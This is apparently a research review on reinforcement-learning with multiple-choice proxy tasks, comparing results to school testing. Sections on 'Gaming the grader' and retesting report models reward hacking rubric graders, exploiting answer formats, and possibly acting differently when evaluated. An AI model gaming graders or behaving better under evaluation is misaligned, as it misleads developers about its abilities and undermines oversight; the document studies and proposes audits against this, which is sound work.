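On questions that a program could grade with or without answer options, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they were given the options before reasoning. The gap was even larger for reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. When a small error leads a model to an answer that isn't listed, it can pick the closest option, but this explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

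Most models beat chance even when they saw the options without the question, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, by 13 points. Raman and colleagues then replaced one option in each four-option question with "No other option is correct". They replaced the right answer in a quarter of the questions and a wrong one in the rest. Accuracy on most benchmarks fell much closer to chance.

Some of this behaviour is valid reasoning. For example, a student can find which option solves an equation by substituting each one into it. But people who ask a model an open question don't usually supply possible answers, so this skill is of little use to them.

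Raman and colleagues only tested finished models, so they can't show that multiple-choice training causes models to exploit the format. A connection is plausible, because reasoning models were generally better at exploiting it and reinforcement learning would reward exploitation wherever it works.

### Keeping the options or removing them

A developer can avoid the problem by removing the options. According to Guo and colleagues, the developers of Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, two reasoning models from Chinese companies, either discarded multiple-choice questions or rewrote them as open ones, because they thought the format harmed training. Guo and colleagues also cite two medical projects with different results. AlphaMed improved after training on multiple-choice questions, while Med-RLVR reports that its model could skip the reasoning and output an answer.

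Guo and colleagues think removing the options wastes useful material. Experts wrote the wrong options to catch particular misconceptions, so a model that picks one has made an error that training can correct. To find out which wrong options help, they kept the question and right answer fixed and varied the number and quality of the wrong ones.

They first took ten-option exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and made versions with two, four, six and eight options. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B scored after training on three of the versions.

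| Options in training | Score with 2 options | Score with 4 options | Score with 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3% | 67.8% | 52.4% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 70.0% | 56.2% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 69.8% | 58.6% |

Lucky guesses don't fully explain the results, because they would have made training with ten options best on every test. Llama instead did best on each of the five tests after training with the same number of options as the test had. The smaller Qwen2-7B did so on three of the five. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, gained 4.3 points on the two-option test after two-option training but only 0.3 points on the ten-option test.

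Part of this mismatch is unrelated to knowledge. After two-option training, Llama and Qwen2 chose A and B too often on ten-option questions, even though the researchers had spread the right answers evenly from A to J. This makes sense because no other letter had earned a reward in training. Training on a mixture of option counts worked almost as well as training on the best single count, so it is a sensible default for a developer who doesn't know what format a model will face.

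To test the quality of the options, Guo and colleagues had a model answer each question eight times and recorded which wrong options it chose. They then built two-option questions from the right answer and one distractor. The next table gives scores on the ten-option test after training on these two-option questions, with each model choosing its own distractors.

| Distractor kept | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
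|---|---|---|
| The one that attracted the fewest errors | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| A random one | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| The one that attracted the most errors | 53.2% | 47.0% |

Guo and colleagues' results suggest that weak distractors do a lot of harm, which differs slightly from their own conclusion that strong distractors are critical. Compared with choosing a distractor at random, choosing the weakest lowered scores by three points in Llama and seven in Qwen, while choosing the strongest raised them by less than one point.

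The training records suggest why. With weak distractors, the models soon got many questions right in every attempt, and their responses became shorter. The algorithm learns by comparing the rewards of the eight attempts at a question, so it learns nothing when all eight rewards are the same.

### Writing better wrong options

Guo and colleagues then developed a procedure to strengthen distractors automatically. A language model generates new wrong options, which are added to the question before the model in training answers it. The procedure keeps wrong options that the model picks and tries to replace the weakest one, for up to seven rounds. They applied it to four-option questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and compared the result with three ways of removing the options. The table shows average scores on five medical benchmarks.

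| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.4% | 48.6% |
| Original options | 40.9% | 49.5% |
| Options removed (best of three methods) | 40.9% | 50.9% |
| Strengthened options | 42.6% | 51.9% |

Strengthening the options added 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama over training on the original questions. But four of the five benchmarks are themselves multiple choice. On the fifth, PubMedQA, which asks for short answers, Qwen still did best with strengthened options. Llama scored 77.6% with them, less than with any of the three ways of removing the options and slightly less than with no training. Guo and colleagues attribute Llama's result to format, since the models trained without options had practised giving short answers. By the same argument, training with options gave models an advantage on the other four benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't settle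 whether removing the options is a mistake.

The gains are also uncertain. Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment three times to check that the results were stable. Their table labels the baseline scores for these repeats as ordinary training, but the scores almost exactly match those of the untrained models. If the label is wrong, the repeats confirm only that training helps. In a separate test of about 100 law questions, a larger model scored 2.7 points higher with strengthened options than with the original ones, an average difference of only about three questions.

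Their worked example, a question about a heart patient, is also odd. The original wrong options had never fooled the model, yet after several rounds of replacement, the three "new" distractors, now counted as effective, are word for word the original ones. This may be an error in the write-up, or eight attempts may be too few to measure a distractor's strength, so that the same option can seem ineffective in one round and effective in the next.

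A procedure that searches for plausible wrong answers can also turn up correct ones. Among the candidate wrong answers for 5,000 questions, 652 meant the same as the correct answer, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1". Guo and colleagues use another model to catch these. If it misses one, the model being trained would be penalised for choosing a correct answer.

Raman and colleagues found that harder options are a less dependable remedy. They compared MMLU, which has four options per question, with MMLU-Pro, which has ten and was meant to be harder. Beating chance from the options alone was harder for most models on MMLU-Pro, but two models did better there. Reasoning models exploited MMLU-Pro more than other models exploited the easier MMLU. The two findings are compatible because Guo and colleagues choose distractors that fool the model they are training, while a benchmark's options stay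 the same as models improve. Developers relying on strong distractors would probably have to keep replacing them.

### Practising in one format or in four

Most of the results so far are scores on multiple-choice tests. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that learns an answer in one format can give it in another. They had language models rewrite each of 11,842 multiple-choice questions as a true/false, a fill-in-the-blank and an open-ended question, with three wordings per format. They counted a question as solved in a format if the model got at least two of the three wordings right.

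The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers they supply. The model doesn't attempt the questions itself or receive rewards during training, so training can't reinforce lucky guesses. The next table shows how GLM4-9B did on questions it had not trained on.

| Training | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill in the blank | Open-ended | Solved in all four |
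|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% | 12.08% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% | 12.09% |
| 30% of questions in four formats, the rest in multiple choice | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% | 16.95% |
| All questions in four formats | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 19.61% |

Multiple-choice training raised the multiple-choice score by more than five points but did not improve open-ended answers. Judged by the first column alone, it would have looked like the best of the four. The full four-format set had about twice as much training data as the multiple-choice set, which could explain some of its lead, but the 30% version had the same amount as the multiple-choice set. When Liu and colleagues chose the 30% from the questions the untrained model answered least consistently across formats, the share solved in all four formats rose slightly further,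 to 17.75%.

Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The share of questions it solved in all four formats rose from 6.7% to 13.4% with four-format training, but only to 6.8% with multiple-choice training alone. Model size also helped. A 32-billion-parameter version of GLM4 solved 26.0% in all four formats before this training, more than the smaller version solved after it. Four-format training raised the larger version's share to 31.1%.

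On an outside benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, the differences were much smaller. Training on four formats raised GLM4-9B's open-ended score from 23.4% to 24.6%, and training on multiple choice lowered it to 22.3%. The large gains may therefore depend partly on test questions that resemble the training questions in wording and style.

Liu and colleagues also discarded questions they couldn't convert into all four formats and grade automatically. Even their open-ended questions have a definite answer, so the experiment shows how a model can fail to produce a fact it can recognise, but provides no evidence about essays.

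### Filling in missing steps

Reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions has improved models' results on tests without options. In *Golden Goose* (2026), Lu, Acuna and colleagues turn text that a program can't check, such as a mathematical proof or a textbook explanation, into multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 removes some important steps from the text and writes plausible but wrong replacements. The model being trained sees the text with a gap and has to pick the missing steps.

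One example is a passage about what happens when someone adds ammonia to a copper sulphate solution. A gap replaces the first reaction, in which ammonia takes a hydrogen ion from water and leaves hydroxide behind. The wrong options include reactions in which ammonia loses an electron or turns hydroxide into water. To choose correctly, the model has to consider what the later steps require, since the next reaction uses up hydroxide.

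Lu and colleagues also tried having the model write the missing steps, with another model as judge. The model tended to ignore the gap and solve the whole problem from the beginning. It failed every attempt on more than 83% of the mathematics questions, so those questions gave it nothing to learn from. With three options, most questions became too easy because the model looked for flaws in the options instead of working out the missing step. With nine options, it had a mix of successes and failures on over 70% of the questions, which is what the training algorithm needs.

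This doesn't prove that the model stopped eliminating options when it had nine options, because Lu and colleagues measured how often it was right and did not check whether its reasoning was sound. Better scores on other tasks are stronger evidence that it learned something useful.

They made more than 700,000 questions in mathematics, programming and science, and added them to the training of two models that had stopped improving on existing RLVR data. The table compares the changes, in percentage points, with those from continuing to train on the old data alone.

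| Subject | 1.5-billion model, old data | 1.5-billion model, with new questions | 4-billion model, old data | 4-billion model, with new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.6 | +2.7 | −1.3 | +2.2 |
| Programming | +1.0 | +2.1 | +0.4 | +2.2 |
| Science | +0.1 | +3.5 | −1.5 | +2.4 |

The mathematics and programming results are the best evidence here that practice in choosing answers can help a model produce them. Those benchmarks gave no options, so the models had to find a solution or write a working program. The science gain is the largest but is less informative because its benchmark, GPQA Diamond, is multiple choice.

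This result has two limitations. The models still practised producing answers while training on the new questions, which may be why the new skill carried over here and not in Liu and colleagues' multiple-choice-only training, although the two experiments also used different training methods. The 4-billion-parameter model also trained for 270 further steps with the new questions but only 156 with the old data alone. More steps on the old data might not have helped, since the model's mathematics and science scores were already falling in that run.

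Lu and colleagues also see improvement on logic puzzles, which the new questions didn't cover, as a sign that the reasoning skills transfer. But the difference was tiny. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 81.3% when trained with the new questions and 81.1% when trained with more of the old data.

For cybersecurity, they trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 180,000 converted questions without the older data. Its average on three benchmarks rose from 74.6% to 79.0%. More than three quarters of that gain came from CTI-MCQ, a multiple-choice benchmark, so this experiment can't show whether the model became better at writing a security report.

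Lu and colleagues show that a model can learn from uncheckable text, but they measure the result on mathematics and programming benchmarks, all of which have answers that a program can check.

### Choosing the better of two answers

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, come closest to testing whether practice in choosing improves open-ended work. They started from preference data, in which a person or another model had chosen between two responses to a prompt. They showed both responses in random order to the model being trained, asked it which was better, and rewarded it for picking the preferred one.

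Converting a task that requires human judgement to multiple choice lets a program check the model's choice during training without new judgements, but only by comparing it with judgements people made earlier. If those people preferred long or flattering responses, training rewards the model for choosing them too.

The usual alternative is a reward model, a second model trained on such preferences to score any response. Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid depending on one, since models in training can learn to exploit its mistakes. But when they trained only on two-option questions, response length collapsed. This is hardly surprising, because a question that asks for A or B rewards a one-letter answer just as well as a longer one. They therefore added a small amount of ordinary training, in which the model wrote full responses and a reward model scored them:

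objective = average reward for choosing + 0.1 × average reward-model score for writing

The writing part used only 5% of a set of about 20,000 prompts. The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, averaged over seven benchmarks of conversation, creative writing and following instructions. "Comparison prompts" come from the preference data, and "general prompts" come from a separate, more varied collection.

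| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.66 |
| Reward model, comparison prompts | 33.85 |
| Choosing, plus reward model on 5% of comparison prompts | 35.60 |
| Reward model, general prompts | 37.47 |
| Choosing, plus reward model on 5% of general prompts | 40.76 |

With the general prompts, the model trained on multiple-choice tasks scored higher than the reward-model baseline on all seven benchmarks. Nearly half of the total gain came from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 28.8 to 39.4. The average gain of 3.29 points is hard to interpret on its own because it combines different scales (MT-Bench scores run only to 10).

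Other runs gave weaker results. With the comparison prompts, the 14-billion-parameter model's score on ArenaHard, a creative-writing benchmark, fell from 3.8 to 3.5 when practice in choosing replaced most of the reward-model training. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, gained only 0.5 points on average and did worse on three benchmarks, including another creative-writing benchmark. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model needs strong reasoning ability before this kind of practice helps much.

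Language models also judged most of the conversation and writing. Such judges often prefer longer responses, but Zhang and colleagues found their model's responses were about as long as the baseline's, so length probably doesn't explain the gain. The judges and whoever labelled the preference data could still both favour something else, such as a confident tone. Ratings from human readers would be better evidence that the writing had improved.

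Practice in choosing did more than expose the model to extra preference data. When Zhang and colleagues used the same pairs in direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred response and less likely to produce the rejected one, the average reached only 33.77. But that model got no practice on the general prompts, which seem to matter a great deal. Replacing roughly 1,000 comparison prompts with the same number of general ones raised the average from 35.60 to 40.76, a larger difference than the model's lead over the reward-model baseline. The missing comparison is a model trained with the reward model on only those 1,000 general prompts. Without it, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from choosing between responses and how much from the small amount of practice in writing them.

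## How far does the evidence from schools apply to training AI?

Schools and AI developers both use tasks that are easy to score in place of the tasks they care about. Much of what schools learned from this seems to hold for models too. A model adapts to the format it practises, and it exploits weaknesses in answer keys and rubrics, perhaps more thoroughly than pupils do. But a developer can easily retest a model and undo bad training, which no school can do with its pupils. The table shows how the parts of school testing correspond to those of AI training.

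| In schools | In training a model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The ability the developer wants | Writing a clear paragraph |
| Test | Converted proxy task | Choosing the best of four paragraphs |
| Teacher | Developer | Choosing the exercises |
| Lesson time | Training data and computing time | 20,000 questions about paragraphs |
| Audit test | Held-out evaluation, on tasks that the developer keeps out of training | Writing paragraphs on new topics |

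The comparison between schools and AI training is weakest for the test itself. A pupil practises for months and sits the state test once, while a model in reinforcement learning gets a score for every attempt, and those scores change the model. A proxy task therefore serves as both practice and exam. Public benchmarks are more like state tests, and they put pressure on the developer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter, warns that developers whose reputation, funding or regulatory standing depends on a benchmark have every incentive to optimise for it instead of the broader ability it is meant to measure.

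### Validity theory applied to AI

Several researchers have recently applied test theory to AI benchmarks. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, compare benchmarks to the puzzle games on LinkedIn, which show fast players a message that they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs". Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, object to claims, based on exam questions, that AI models have general reasoning ability.

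*A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, about 22% of which did not define what they measured. A benchmark without validity evidence, like a thermometer nobody has checked, may still be accurate, but relying on it is risky. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) therefore goes too far when it concludes that the lack of such evidence makes many benchmarks largely useless.

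Answer keys can be wrong too. About 8.8% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of mathematics problems, have faults such as a key that accepts "$7" but rejects "$7.00". When Truong and colleagues removed those questions from a ranking of 11 models, one model rose from ninth place to second. Training on the faulty questions would reward the wrong answers.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adopts Michael Kane's approach of listing the claims that a score has to support, and adds that broader claims need more evidence. For a model that practises choosing paragraphs, the list might be:

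- The answer key marks the better paragraph as right.
- The model would do as well on other questions of this kind.
- Models that choose better paragraphs also write better ones.
- Training a model to choose paragraphs makes it write better.

Research on benchmarks mostly concerns the first three claims. A developer who trains on the proxy task needs the fourth as well.

Some researchers doubt that test theory carries over so easily to AI. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a model, because the model's answers to different questions may not correlate as people's do. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) treats benchmarking as a form of educational measurement but interprets its scores only as performance, not underlying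 competence.

This is a good reason not to assume that the correlation of 0.96 between formats among physics students also holds among models. It matters less for the evidence on coaching, because a learner can exploit a weak test without having human-like abilities.

### Correlation and transfer

A high correlation between students' scores on the two formats doesn't show that practising one will improve the other, and the same is true of models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks for convergent validity (whether tests of the same ability agree) and discriminant validity (whether tests of different abilities give different results). But a larger model with more training will often be better at both choosing answers and writing them, so the two scores could correlate highly across models even if practice in choosing did nothing for writing.

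Liu and colleagues' multiple-choice training, which improved a model's choices but not its open-ended answers, is a good example of practice that didn't transfer.

The correlation is still informative. If both formats depend on knowing chemistry, training that teaches chemistry should help with both. Lu and colleagues' models got better at mathematics and programming problems without answer options after practising with multiple-choice questions, although they kept practising open problems too. The school evidence and the model experiments therefore both indicate that practice in one format can help with the other, but a developer has to test whether it does.

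Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) give a further reason for caution in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* They cite research in which models' judgements of answers were inconsistent with the answers they produced, and conclude that choosing an answer and producing one are separate skills.

### Adapting to the format

Models adapt to the format they practise. Guo and colleagues found that training on two-option questions left models weaker on ten-option questions. They then added eight more wrong options to every training question and repeated the training. The table shows scores on the ten-option test.

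| Training questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Two options, plus eight written by the model itself | 56.1% | 50.7% |
| Two options, plus eight written by a much larger model | 56.3% | 50.9% |
| The original ten options | 58.6% | 50.1% |

The larger model's options helped barely more than those written by the model being trained. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from practising with the right number of options, and little from the larger model's knowledge.

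However, students adapt partly by thinking ahead. They study differently when they hear that an exam will be an essay. In the model experiments, training strengthened whatever had earned rewards, so those experiments are not evidence about test expectancy. They are closer to Koczor's study of Roman numerals, in which pupils who had practised translating in one direction did badly in the other.

Models' adaptation to a test format may also be easier to correct than students'. When practice in choosing made a model's responses much shorter, Zhang and colleagues added a small amount of practice in writing. Students who had prepared for recognition tests, however, kept some of their old habits even after several recall tests. The model experiments described here didn't switch formats during training, so they can't show whether a model's habits would last as long.

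### Skills that nobody rewards

In schools, an extra hour of test practice usually takes an hour from something else, but a developer with money for more computing time can add multiple-choice questions without removing anything. Students can also get out of practice over a summer, whereas a model's writing changes only if training changes it. We might therefore expect unrewarded skills to stay the same in a model when they would decline in a school.

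After multiple-choice training, Liu and colleagues' model got slightly worse at filling in blanks and on an outside open-ended test. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger declines in a model trained to write medical answers that would score well on rubrics. On a seven-point scale, its answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness and 0.9 for factual correctness, two qualities the rubrics hardly rewarded. The school evidence therefore seems to apply when the reward discourages a skill, as rewarding extra facts discourages brevity. The damage may be slight if the skill is merely unrewarded.

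Developers might also neglect skills that popular benchmarks don't measure. Balepur and colleagues count 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as multiple choice, but they estimate that only about 7% of requests in a set of real ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare something. This mismatch doesn't show that OpenAI neglected writing, because it only concerns what OpenAI measured. The training experiments can't show that either.

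### Gaming the grader

When American states replaced multiple choice with written tasks, some teachers began teaching to the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found something similar in models. A grading model checked each response to a medical or science question against a rubric written for that question. The model being trained never saw the rubrics, so its scores were its only way to learn what they rewarded.

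To find undeserved credit, the researchers had three stronger models apply the same rubrics. The last column of the table gives the share of newly earned credit that all three rejected.

| Grader | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weaker | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
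| Stronger | Medicine | 92% | 15–21% throughout |
| Stronger | Science | 92% | 19–28% throughout |

The 83% agreement was measured on responses from a model that had not yet trained on that grader's scores, so it may not hold after training. Essay-scoring programs have the same problem once pupils learn what raises the score. In many of the cases where the grader gave undeserved credit, the rubric had two requirements and the grader accepted a response that met only one.

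The stronger grader made far fewer mistakes, but the rubrics still had gaps. Judges from the panel preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged without them. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should include rather than mistakes it should avoid. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a rubric point for advising the user to see a healthcare provider, which a model can earn by adding the same disclaimer to every answer.

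The exact figures are uncertain because the judges of overall quality were themselves models and the researchers couldn't afford to repeat their runs. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) checked the mechanism by deliberately giving a grader known biases, so they could see when a model in training began to exploit them.

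Training on open tasks can still be worth the effort. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, trained a model to write small web applications. Their grader first checked the format and the code, and awarded rubric points only if the application passed. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score by 14.4 percentage points on one benchmark and 4.5 on another. They also report gains on other kinds of task. But it is easier to specify what a button should do than what makes medical advice good, and the same rubrics defined both the tasks and the rewards.

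Of the four lessons from schools, the model experiments support this one most clearly. Gaming continues on open tasks, but a better grader reduces it considerably.

### Where models differ from pupils

Pupils and teachers have reasons to care about a subject besides the test. Some American teachers, for example, taught one version of a topic for the test and another for understanding. A model in reinforcement learning has no purpose besides the reward. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that nothing keeps a model from adapting to an evaluation, whereas people often ignore even obvious ways to improve a score. This is true of rewards, which suggests that gaming will be worse in models than in schools. It is less true of benchmarks, which affect a model only if the developer trains on them or uses the results to make decisions.

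Unlike a school, however, a developer can undo training that went wrong by returning to an earlier version of the model. The medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the weaker grader did best on an outside test, HealthBench, at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The developer could keep the version from step 200.

Retesting is also much easier with a model than with a pupil. A reliable score on California's hands-on science test would take two hours or more of a pupil's time. A model can attempt a thousand tasks without fatigue, and a reliable score may take fewer. Truong and colleagues describe a safety benchmark of 4,985 items in which 31 well-chosen items gave a reliability of 0.95. They used adaptive testing, which chooses each question based on earlier answers, as some admissions tests do. For open-ended work, however, someone still has to grade the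 responses.

Retesting a model is easy, but it is useful only if the tasks are new to the model. Balepur and colleagues cite a finding that 45% of one reading benchmark's test set was in GPT-3's training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), which compares benchmark-driven AI to exam-driven schooling, finds that models with similar scores can differ substantially in how trustworthy those scores are. There is also evidence that models can detect when someone is evaluating them, so good behaviour on an audit may not carry over to ordinary use.

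A language model has already learned from a great deal of open-ended writing before multiple-choice training begins. It may therefore need only a little training to use skills it already has, while a pupil who has never written an essay would have to learn them. This makes it more likely that practice on multiple-choice questions will help the model with writing, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues cite research in which models improved substantially even when the rewards were spurious, so an improvement after multiple-choice training doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the questions.

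### Testing practices worth borrowing

Testing the model on audit tasks in another format is probably the best first step. Without such tasks, Liu and colleagues would have thought their multiple-choice training had succeeded. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes an audit, run every 20 training steps, in which the training grader and a stronger model from a different family both score responses to unfamiliar tasks. If the gap between their scores grows, the model being trained is probably learning to exploit the training grader.

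For a model, "unannounced" has to mean that the people training it don't see the audit tasks or use the scores to choose between versions. Otherwise the audit becomes another training target. The main drawback is that someone has to keep writing new tasks. An article in *Issues in Science and Technology* proposes that major evaluations should expire unless someone regularly checks that they still work.

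Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same responses without the rubric. With the weaker grader, this measure stopped improving at around the same time as the panel's scores, while the training score kept rising. Because the measure depends on the rubric, it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

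Some evidence also supports mixing formats. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, it made a model more consistent across formats without needing more training data. This takes moderate effort for questions with definite answers, since a language model can rewrite them in other formats. Essay questions need a grader, which the model being trained may learn to exploit.

If a developer uses multiple choice, weak distractors are worth replacing because they did the most harm in Guo and colleagues' experiments. A model can write the replacements, so the main costs are computing time and checking, but the developer has to repeat the work as the model being trained improves.

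Balepur and colleagues also suggest borrowing penalties for wrong answers from human tests. Such penalties are rare there, partly because they make students anxious, but the researchers "think it is fine to stress LLMs". A penalty alone would do little in training, where only the differences in score between attempts at the same question matter. Subtracting a third of a point for a wrong answer only widens the gap between right and wrong from 1 point to 4/3. The model would also need the option of declining to answer and scoring zero.

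Using many varied tasks makes it harder to learn the peculiarities of any one of them. The evidence for this is strongest in schools, where gains often disappeared when students took an unfamiliar test. The closest equivalent for models is the method in *Rubric Dropout*, which leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step. This is easy to do, but it can't add a criterion missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. Writing tasks that differ in more than their surface details takes more work and probably requires some experts.

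Grading by experts who don't know which model wrote each response is the practice with the least direct evidence, because both Zhang and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues relied largely on models to judge overall quality. Grading a sample this way would be practical. An expert who spends five minutes on each of 300 pairs of responses needs 25 hours, and the result estimates a model's share of wins to within about six percentage points. Experts have their own preferences, but the model in training has had no chance to learn them.

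### An experiment that would settle more

Zhang and colleagues came close to the needed experiment, but their comparison lacked expert graders and used different preference data for the two methods. Training in choosing used one collection of preferences, while the reward model that scored the writing had learned from others. If one method did better, the reason might be that its data contained better judgements.

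A fairer experiment would start with prompts for a page of open-ended writing, such as advice to a patient, and pairs of responses that experts have ranked. Researchers would give copies of one model the same amount of training in five ways:

- choosing the better response in each pair;
- writing responses, with scores from a reward model trained only on those pairs;
- choosing, with a small amount of writing added;
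- the same small set of writing prompts alone, repeated as often as necessary;
- writing responses, with random scores.

The fourth group provides the comparison that Zhang and colleagues lacked, and the last group would show how much the model improves regardless of the reward. At five points during training, experts would compare each model's responses to new prompts with the untrained model's, without knowing which was which. The researchers would not use these judgements in training. They would also track how well each model chooses between new pairs.

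If the third group wrote better than the fourth, practice in choosing would have helped with writing. If the first group got better at choosing while the experts saw no improvement in its writing, the proxy score would be inflated in the same way as a state test score. Grading the writing throughout training would also show whether it improved at first and then got worse, which a single comparison at the end could miss.

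Each of Zhang and colleagues' runs used 32 processors for about 12 hours, or about 384 processor-hours. Three runs for each of the five groups would take about 5,760 processor-hours, which would cost about $17,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. If experts compared 100 pairs per run at each of the five points, at five minutes a pair, they would need 625 hours. At $100 an hour that is $62,500, so most of the budget would pay for the experts' time.
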